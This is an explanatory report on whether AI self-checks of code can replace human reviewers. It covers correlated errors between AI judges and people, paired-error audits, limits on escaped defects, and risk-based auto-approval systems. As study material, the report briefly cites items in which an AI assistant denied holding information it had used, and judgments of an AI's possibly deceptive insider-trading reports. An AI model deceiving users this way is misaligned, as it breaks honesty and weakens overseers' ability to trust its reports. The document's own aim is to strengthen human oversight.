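The self-check and the reviewer miss the same 140 of the 500 defects, or 28%, so their phi is (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.245, or about 0.33. The self-check and the second model miss the same 32%, so their phi is (0.32 − 0.16) / 0.24, or about 0.67. The second model would be a better addition than the reviewer only if its phi with the self-check were below 0.5.

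Two human reviewers also miss some of the same defects, which matters if the self-check would replace one of them. Two typical reviewers would let 125 defects through if their misses were independent, but about 166 if their phi were 0.33. A reviewer and the self-check let 140 through, so the replacement would let fewer defects through than two people would if the phi between those people is above 0.12. A team can measure that phi by having two people separately review the same defective changes.

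### The effective number of votes

With more than two checkers, the average phi shows how much independent evidence they provide together. Kohli converts it into an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average phi across all pairs of judges. The k judges are worth k votes if their errors are independent (φ̄ = 0) and one vote if their errors are identical (φ̄ = 1).

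Kohli's nine AI judges had an average phi of 0.391 on the main set of questions, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes, compared with 2.35 and 2.48 on the other two sets. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because at this phi even an unlimited number would amount to only 2.6 effective votes. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

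For human panels, Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the questions, which suggests that people's errors are much less alike. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each question from those given by 100 annotators, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. The estimates therefore leave out any tendency of particular people, such as colleagues with the same training, to make the same mistakes.

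The answer key is also biased towards people, because it is the majority view of the same annotators. When most annotators make the same mistake, models that avoid it appear to share an error. These figures therefore probably overstate the real difference between people and models.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but the average phi between them was 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. When one leading model was paired with one small open model, the average phi was 0.07.

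Weaker judges could therefore improve a majority vote. Six leading models averaged 89% accuracy and five small ones 66%. Adding the small models doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of votes does not predict how often a majority will be right, so a team should not choose checkers by their independence alone.

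Shared errors can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. In one of Hossain and colleagues' analyses, ten judges voted on samples of 100 response pairs. Treating the 1,000 votes in each sample as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each response pair counted once.

### People and AI on the same tasks

Three related studies measured how often people are right when an AI is wrong. In the first, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI, which could search the web, judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority verdict of several people was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdict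 for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This arrangement sends people only the cases the AI is unsure about. Judging from the figures, just over half of the AI's errors were in the other sentences, where nobody would have corrected them. In code review, the equivalent would be defects that the self-check confidently passed. The researchers chose the confidence threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

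In a broader test, the gain almost disappeared. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on 1,886 questions covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and deception. In the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have gained at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The best rule based on confidence gained 0.4 points, and the study was far too small to distinguish this from chance.

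Xu and colleagues recruited members of the public, although some of the questions were hard even for specialists. Experts might have corrected more of the AI's errors. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not predict its accuracy, so it could not be used to decide when to ask a person.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people with two models, much as in the running example. They gave 3,957 items to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and groups of three people, and used each group's most common answer. The tasks included judging whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The last column of the table shows how accurate each pair would be if an item counted as correct whenever either member got it right.

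| Pair | Phi | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People and one model | 0.41 | 78.1–79.1% |
| Sonnet and Gemini | 0.60 | 74.9% |

People were slightly less accurate overall than Sonnet or Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. At least on tasks like these, a person can therefore be a more useful checker than a more accurate AI.

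The choice of tasks probably makes this look more common than it is. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because people cannot add much when a model is nearly always right. They rejected a test of finding backdoors in code, for example, on which the model scored 95.8%. The phi of 0.41 is also for three members of the public answering together, and it could be quite different for one professional code reviewer.

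People may have done better partly because they were more cautious. On one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. This is another reason to compare a person and a second model at similar false-alarm rates.

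The pattern reversed on another task, so caution doesn't explain everything. When judging reports from an AI that had received insider-trading tips, people correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive. People made the reverse mistake on two.

It was also hard to know when to trust the people. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for choosing between person and model in each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of whichever of the two was more accurate alone. A code-review team can avoid this choice by stopping a change when either the person or the self-check flags it, but it then has to deal with false alarms from both.

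### What changes when people see the AI's answer

The phi of 0.41 comes from people who worked without AI help. Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Help | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right | People's overall accuracy |
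|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | Fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | +7.3 points | Fell from 62.5% to 61.7% |
| Task divided by Gemini | Fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | +11.5 points | Rose from 62.5% to 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not show that people were now correcting far fewer of the AI's errors. In one item, an assistant told a user that people in the user's demographic were less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people who worked alone called this deceptive. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions did not, even though one of the suggestions was the correct answer.

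The researchers cannot confirm that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. But the effect could be large enough to matter in the running example. Suppose that when the reviewer sees the self-check's verdicts, the number of defects they catch among the 200 the self-check passed falls from 60 to about 34, the same proportional drop as with Sonnet's suggestions. Suppose also that the number they catch among the 300 it flagged rises from 190 to 240.

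The reviewer's miss rate would fall from 50% to 45%, but phi would rise from 0.33 to 0.62, and the number of escaped errors would rise from 140 to 166. The reviewer would then add less than the second model, which lets 160 errors escape. To detect this, the team has to look separately at the defects that the self-check passed.

People's accuracy depends on what they are shown. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of presenting an AI's fact-checking, using the sentences where the AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining the AI's confident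 verdicts with majority verdicts from people who saw only the evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

For code review, this suggests showing people a failing test or the relevant part of the specification without the self-check's conclusion. But the benefit may not last. In a later round, the same pool of fact-checkers had become more accurate through practice, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

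Xu and colleagues found a milder effect when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Showing the answers did no measurable harm, and it did not clearly help people overrule the AI.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI.

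The AI can also copy the person. In an analysis of 58 cases from another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A team that wants two independent reviews should therefore hide the human reviewer's comments from the AI too when it checks its own work.

### Shared errors in medical diagnosis

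Medical studies can show how much people's errors overlap with an AI's when the two work separately. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) studied 729 breast cancers from an Australian screening programme. In every case, two radiologists had reported an earlier mammogram as normal. Experts who re-examined those earlier mammograms concluded that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and that the radiologists should have acted on them.

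| AI model | Detected among cancers the radiologists had missed | Detected among the other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| GMIC | 83.0% | 89.5% |
| GLAM | 79.8% | 87.3% |

Both AI models were about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer if the radiologists had missed it. They also detected a smaller share of cancers when two radiologists disagreed about exactly where the cancer was. GMIC found 95.5% of cancers on which the radiologists' markings matched almost perfectly and 90.8% of those on which they matched poorly. Some cancers are evidently hard for both people and AI to see, but the models detected about four in five of the cancers that two radiologists had missed.

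Those detection rates don't show how many extra cancers a screening programme would find. Jiang and colleagues included only cancers that screening eventually detected, so they had no known cases diagnosed between screening rounds. Half the cases in their test set were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening, and the experts who judged which cancers had been missed knew the women had cancer. ScreenTrustCAD, which added an AI to two radiologists in ordinary screening, is a better guide to the likely gain.

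The overlap was also partial when physicians and language models diagnosed written cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with physicians on 2,133 cases, using more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from the physicians. Four of the models did better than the average physician.

Each model left the correct diagnosis out of its top five in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians had listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, compared with 51% of all cases. So the cases the models missed were also harder for physicians, but a physician could still correct about a third of the misses. These percentages imply a phi of roughly 0.3 between a physician's errors and a model's.

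Zöller and colleagues found that adding even one physician's answers to a model's improved the combined diagnosis. But adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The study used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are much weaker than today's. Current models would probably miss fewer diagnoses, and physicians might find the remaining errors harder to correct.

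### A paired-error audit

Phi varies between tasks, so Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure shared errors on its own cases before adopting an AI. Their audit works as follows:

1. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the AI's output.
2. A fixed version of the AI receives the same information and gives its own answer.
3. Evaluators score both answers against an answer key chosen in advance.
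4. They sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the AI wrong, and both wrong.

The proposal includes an invented audit of 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of them, only the AI in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. In total, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The observed rate of 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%) is 2.1 times as high.

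The phi for these figures is only about 0.10. When errors are rare, phi can be low even if two parties fail together twice as often as expected, so the overlap could seem harmless from phi alone. A team should also report the number of shared errors and the number expected under independence.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject an AI if the shared-error rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. In their example, that limit is about 0.86%, and the whole confidence interval is above it, so the AI fails. If the interval includes the limit, the audit is inconclusive, and the hospital must examine more cases or restrict how it uses the AI.

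At these error rates, even a clinician and an AI whose errors were independent would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. In 1,000 cases, they would share about seven errors on average, but the whole confidence interval would stay below the limit only if they shared two or fewer. In 20,000 cases, they would share about 142 on average and could pass with up to about 145. An inconclusive result from 1,000 cases is therefore almost no evidence that the clinician and the AI share blind spots.

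Requiring near-independence may also be too strict. Knight and Leveson found that even programs people write separately tend to fail on the same inputs, so most useful checkers will share some misses. In the running example, the reviewer and the self-check share 140 misses, which is 1.4 times the 100 expected and would fail a limit of 1.2. Yet adding the reviewer reduces escaped errors from 200 to 140. The number of escaped errors is a better basis for deciding whether to add a checker, while the ratio helps explain why that number is higher than expected.

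A team using the audit for code review should calculate the expected number of shared misses from the 500 defective changes alone, and the expected number of shared false alarms from the sound ones. The calculation has to change because a clinician can misdiagnose any patient, but a reviewer can miss a defect only in a defective change. If the team counted misses across all 10,000 changes, the self-check would miss 2% and the reviewer 2.5%, so the expected number of shared misses would be only five. The actual 140 would be 28 times that, and phi would be 0.62 instead of 0.33.

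The team also needs a large enough sample of defects that the self-check missed. In a test with 200 defects, the self-check would miss 80. Of those 80, the reviewer would miss 56, or 70%, and the second model would miss 64, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's rate would run from about 59% to 79%, so the test could easily be too small to show which of the two catches more of what the self-check misses.

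Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, tighter limit for errors that could cause serious harm, and a second audit in which clinicians can see the AI's output. They also recommend repeating the audit after every significant change to the AI, because a model can become more accurate but less useful alongside people. For example, if an update reduced the self-check's misses from 200 to 150 but the reviewer missed all 150, escaped errors would rise from 140 to 150, even if the reviewer's overall miss rate stayed the same.

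## Deciding whether the self-check is enough

A team that has measured misses, false alarms and shared errors can estimate how many defects would escape under each review arrangement. Before it sees the results, it should set a limit on escaped defects in each severity class. It should then rule out every arrangement that exceeds a limit and pick the cheapest of the rest. Few teams seem to have rules this explicit. In the survey Kerner reports, only 14% of respondents said their organisation has clearly defined, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

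### Setting limits and choosing an arrangement

The limits should reflect how much harm the users and the company can tolerate, not how well the self-check scored. Suppose the team in the running example can tolerate 200 ordinary and 20 severe escaped defects per 10,000 changes, and counts one severe defect as equal to 20 ordinary ones. The team could have experts read the 2,000 riskiest changes after the self-check. They would catch 22 of the ordinary and 24 of the severe defects that the self-check missed.

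| Arrangement | Human reviews | Ordinary defects escaped | Severe defects escaped | Within both limits? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check alone | 0 | 165 | 35 | No | 865 |
| Typical reviewer on every change | 10,000 | 235 | 15 | No | 535 |
| Self-check, with experts on the riskiest 2,000 | 2,000 | 143 | 11 | Yes | 363 |
| Expert on every change | 10,000 | 95 | 5 | Yes | 195 |

The self-check alone lets through too many severe defects, and the typical reviewer lets through too many ordinary ones. Expert review meets both limits, whether experts read every change or only the riskiest ones after the self-check. The team should choose the second option because it takes only a fifth as many reviews.

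The decision needs separate limits on ordinary and severe defects as well as the harm total, because in the total alone a large enough reduction in ordinary defects could offset any number of severe ones.

The table gives long-run averages, which a team would have to estimate in practice. If the team had seen 11 severe defects escape in a batch of 10,000 changes, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 5 to 20, only just within the limit. To be confident of meeting a limit, a team should check that the top of the interval falls within it.

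The team also needs a monthly or quarterly limit on the total number of escaped defects, because that total affects users more directly than the rate does. Wang reports that Anthropic's main code repository went from about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If the rate of escaped errors stayed constant, there would be 12 times as many of them. In the separate repository for Claude Code, merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that developers reverted fell by more than 40%. If the changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%.

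### When matching people is the wrong standard

A self-check can match human reviewers and still be unsafe. Suppose the software controls insulin pumps and the team can tolerate only two severe defects. Typical reviewers let through 15, so a self-check that only matched them would let through far too many. Even the expert lets through five, so the team can't solve its problem by choosing a different reviewer. It needs better tests, formal proofs or fewer changes.

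A self-check can also be good enough even if it does worse than the current reviewers. Suppose two experts have to approve every correction to a product's help pages. Of 50 errors in these corrections, the experts miss two and the self-check misses 20. If the errors are typing mistakes that anyone can fix in a minute, and the team can tolerate 30 of them getting through, the team is wasting the experts' time by having them review the corrections.

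When both the current reviewers and the self-check exceed the limits, the human baseline still shows whether switching would reduce harm in the meantime.

The Claude Code team uses its own past record as the baseline. According to Wang, the team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't increase. It also counts human approvals and comments, and measures how long changes wait for a person. This baseline is practical because the team already has the data, but using it means accepting whatever incident rate the team had before. It also depends on people noticing defects, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

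### How the choice depends on severity and the cost of review

The most efficient arrangement depends on how much worse a severe defect is than an ordinary one and how long a review takes. Suppose an ordinary defect creates two hours of work, so doubling the harm figures in the table converts them to hours. If an expert review takes ten minutes, reading the riskiest 2,000 changes takes about 330 hours and prevents about 1,000 hours of harm. Reading the other 8,000 would take another 1,330 hours and prevent only 336 hours of harm.

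If a severe defect does as much harm as *w* ordinary ones, the harm is 165 + 35*w* for the self-check alone, 143 + 11*w* with expert review of the riskiest changes, and 95 + 5*w* with expert review of everything. The next table shows which of the three has the lowest total of harm and review time.

| Time per expert review | Self-check alone is cheapest | Experts on the riskiest 2,000 | Experts on every change |
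|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | *w* below 2.6 | 2.6 to 48 | Above 48 |
| 10 minutes | *w* below 6 | 6 to 103 | Above 103 |
| 30 minutes | *w* below 20 | 20 to 325 | Above 325 |
| 60 minutes | *w* below 41 | 41 to 659 | Above 659 |

At a weight of 20, expert review of the riskiest changes is worthwhile if each review takes less than about 30 minutes. For the remaining changes, the limit is about two and a half minutes. Typical reviewers let through more defects of both kinds than the combination does, so having them read everything can be the best choice here only if an expert's review costs more than five times as much as theirs.

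The option with the lowest total must still meet the limits. With a weight of 5 and ten-minute reviews, the self-check alone has the lowest total, but it lets through 35 severe defects when the limit is 20. A conflict like this suggests that the team judged the seriousness of a severe defect differently when it chose the weight than when it set the limit, and it should reconsider both.

### Letting a checker decide what people read

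The combination works only if the changes are sorted well enough for the dangerous ones to reach the experts. Nie and colleagues studied a similar problem in October 2026, using AI-written solutions to hard mathematical problems. Valid solutions are rare, and experts have time to read only some of the candidates. Because rejecting a valid solution could lose a discovery, Nie and colleagues limit the share of valid solutions that the checker may reject to 0%, 5% or 10%. Within that limit, the checker should reject as many invalid solutions as possible, an approach they call one-sided verification.

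The OSVerify system divides a solution into parts and looks for possible errors in each part and in the whole. It then judges each possible error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts for any one error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold. With a higher threshold, it accepts more valid solutions but also more invalid ones.

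With a 5% limit and the open model gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of invalid solutions to university competition problems. Voting over 16 judgments of each whole solution by the same model rejected 38.4%. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates are valid and that both methods keep 19 of them. With voting, the experts also receive about 604 invalid candidates, so they read about 33 candidates for every valid one they find. With OSVerify, they receive about 290 invalid candidates and read about 16 for every valid one.

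Across the benchmarks, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions that people would have to read by 46% on average, or 57% after extra training for the step that checks possible errors. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure the results. In a smaller test, they chose the threshold on 100 other valid solutions, and OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and two of 50 valid ones (4%). With a sample this small, the true rate of rejecting valid solutions could be as high as 14%, well over the limit.

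Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, with stronger models, to review 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems in mathematics. It found errors in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and experts confirmed the errors. The main conclusions remained valid after revision. In another paper, OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

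These cases are good evidence that a different method of checking can find errors that repeated reviews miss, but they don't provide a miss rate, because nobody knows how many errors remain. They also show why a team must define "valid" before it sets a limit. A checker should reject all 11 preprints if any real error makes a paper invalid, but none of them if the error must overturn the main conclusion.

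Code review needs the opposite limit. Most changes are sound, and the more serious mistake is letting a severe defect through without a person reading it. The team should limit the share of severe defects that the checker passes without human review and, within that limit, send people as few sound changes as possible.

Meta already sorts code changes by risk on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which can merge low-risk changes without human review. A machine-learning model predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident. If the predicted risk is low enough, an AI reviewer reads the change and can approve it only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every edit is of a safe type, such as removing unused code. People review the changes that fail. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream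 with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now uses a similar system for changes from its own maintainers.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Compared with other changes, the ones RADAR reviewed caused incidents a fiftieth as often, and developers reverted them a third as often. When Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety.

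However, RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, which could explain much of the difference. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents less than a thirteenth as often as the flagged ones, even if reviewers treated both groups the same. The researchers say their comparison is not a causal estimate. A better test would compare RADAR with people on the same low-risk changes.

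If a risk model this accurate chose 1,000 changes for the experts in the running example, and caught 60% of the 35 severe defects that the self-check had missed, the other 14 would never reach an expert. The risk model might do even worse if it also wrote the code, because a model that has misread a requirement may also rate the resulting change as safe. A team can reduce this problem by basing the risk score partly on facts that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as whether the change affects payments or passwords.

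### Whether people still need to review code

Some companies have already stopped requiring a person to approve every change. When Anthropic announced its commercial review tool, it said approving changes was "still a human call". By October 2026, the Claude Code team's classifier was exempting some changes from human approval, though a person always had to approve changes to certain parts of the code.

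In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that this should become normal. He believes that coding agents can now find defects, enforce style and explain changes more cheaply than people can. In his view, having people approve code written by agents gives a false sense of safety, because reviewers can't closely examine so much plausible code and end up approving it by default. Review also takes up 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. Monperrus expects that as agents improve, there will be fewer defects that only people catch.

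Monperrus accepts that AI reviewers can miss defects, so he proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to agree on each change. He also accepts that a model may miss the kinds of security flaw it tends to write, so he would have leading models specialised in security approve the code. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

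Ghanem, writing in July 2026, agrees that independence doesn't have to come from people. Other models can provide some of it, and static analysers and proof checkers can provide it for the errors they cover. But he argues that people should keep authority over the specification, accountability for the results and the power to halt the system, none of which requires them to approve every change. He would let AI act alone when a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence over the inputs. A change to login code would still need a person's approval, and the reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the AI's.

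In practice, Monperrus and Ghanem would both let most routine changes merge without human approval and keep people involved in the riskiest ones. They differ mainly in the evidence they require first. Monperrus relies on what agents can do in general, while Ghanem wants the team to measure the coincident-failure ratio for its particular author and checker.

The evidence Monperrus cites on review quality dates mostly from 2022 and 2023, and there is now stronger general evidence that agents are capable reviewers, such as Claude Opus 5's results on CRBugBench. But general ability doesn't settle whether a self-check is enough for a particular team. In the running example, the self-check finds more defects than the typical reviewer and still does more harm.

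Monperrus's claim that human review of AI-written code is often superficial is better supported. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written changes received no review and people often steered the agent instead of independently checking its code. In Kerner's survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. These findings are a good argument against requiring a person to approve every change, but not for removing people altogether. Shi and colleagues found that people can correct errors that a second, more accurate model would miss.

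Monperrus also co-authored the study by Ron and colleagues, which tested whether several agents can replace human review. Majority voting among agent-written programs reduced failures but could not correct mistakes that most of the programs shared. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using several agents therefore helps, but they can agree because they misread the specification in the same way, and someone has to decide what an ambiguous requirement means.

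Ghanem's paper doesn't report a new experiment either, and he presents his main claims as hypotheses to test. One is that when there are many changes, auditing a sample catches more errors than having people approve every change. In the running example, a random sample is unlikely to achieve this. Typical reviewers who read everything catch 50% of the defects. Experts who read a random fifth of the changes would catch 80% of the defects in that fifth, or 16% of the total. Random auditing would catch more only if rushed reviewers caught fewer than 16%. Choosing riskier changes to audit would improve on this, and an audit might also reveal a recurring mistake that the team could fix everywhere.

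Ghanem reserves three responsibilities for people, and authority over the specification is the best justified. In the earlier example of the 14-day cancellation period, an AI could point out that the rule is ambiguous, but the company has to decide what it means.

Accountability has a different justification. It is a legal and organisational arrangement, as Ghanem acknowledges, and naming a responsible person doesn't make that person better at finding errors. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Someone can still take responsibility for such a product, as executives do for products they didn't design, but they need reliable figures on how many errors get past checking and how serious they are.

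Being able to halt a release helps only when someone notices a problem. The Claude Code team releases changes to Anthropic's employees first and can quickly turn off a faulty feature. This limits the damage if the home page crashes, but not if a security hole silently exposes private files. A team that relies on undoing mistakes should therefore set a stricter limit on severe defects that are hard to detect.

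### When to assess the self-check again

The results apply only to the model, kind of work and reviewers that the team tested. If any of these changes in a way that could alter the results, the team should bring back human review for the affected work until it has new measurements.

The team should test the self-check again after every model update, even if the new version scores higher on public benchmarks. Ghanem recommends measuring the coincident-failure ratio again whenever the author's or the checker's model, vendor or fine-tuning changes. The team can keep a private set of defects for these tests, but it should regularly replace some of the defects. Otherwise, developers may gradually adjust the self-check to suit the test.

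A new kind of work needs its own evidence too. You can learn little about payment code from good results on web pages. At Meta, each set of instructions for producing automated changes must qualify for exemption from human review. Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of them. It must also have a minimum number of merged changes, because even after 100 changes without an incident, the true incident rate could be about 3%. Meta can also pause automation for any use that causes an incident.

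Reviewers' judgments may change over time even if the AI stays the same. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during this period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

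Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had probably grown used to approving AI-written code, but they can't rule out that the code had improved. A team can distinguish between these explanations by seeding the review queue with defects. Reviewers should still catch as many of these as before if the code has improved, but will catch fewer if they are deferring to the AI. Another warning sign is a reviewer who never overrules an AI known to make mistakes. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

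The team should also repeat the paired-error audit periodically, because shared misses can rise even if neither the reviewers nor the self-check gets worse overall, for example if reviewers begin asking the same model for help. In the running example, an average of 11 severe defects per 10,000 changes escape both the self-check and the experts. Chance alone would produce 18 or more in only about 3% of batches of that size, so a count of 18 is a good reason to investigate. But some escaped defects take months to appear, and seeded severe defects can reveal the problem sooner.
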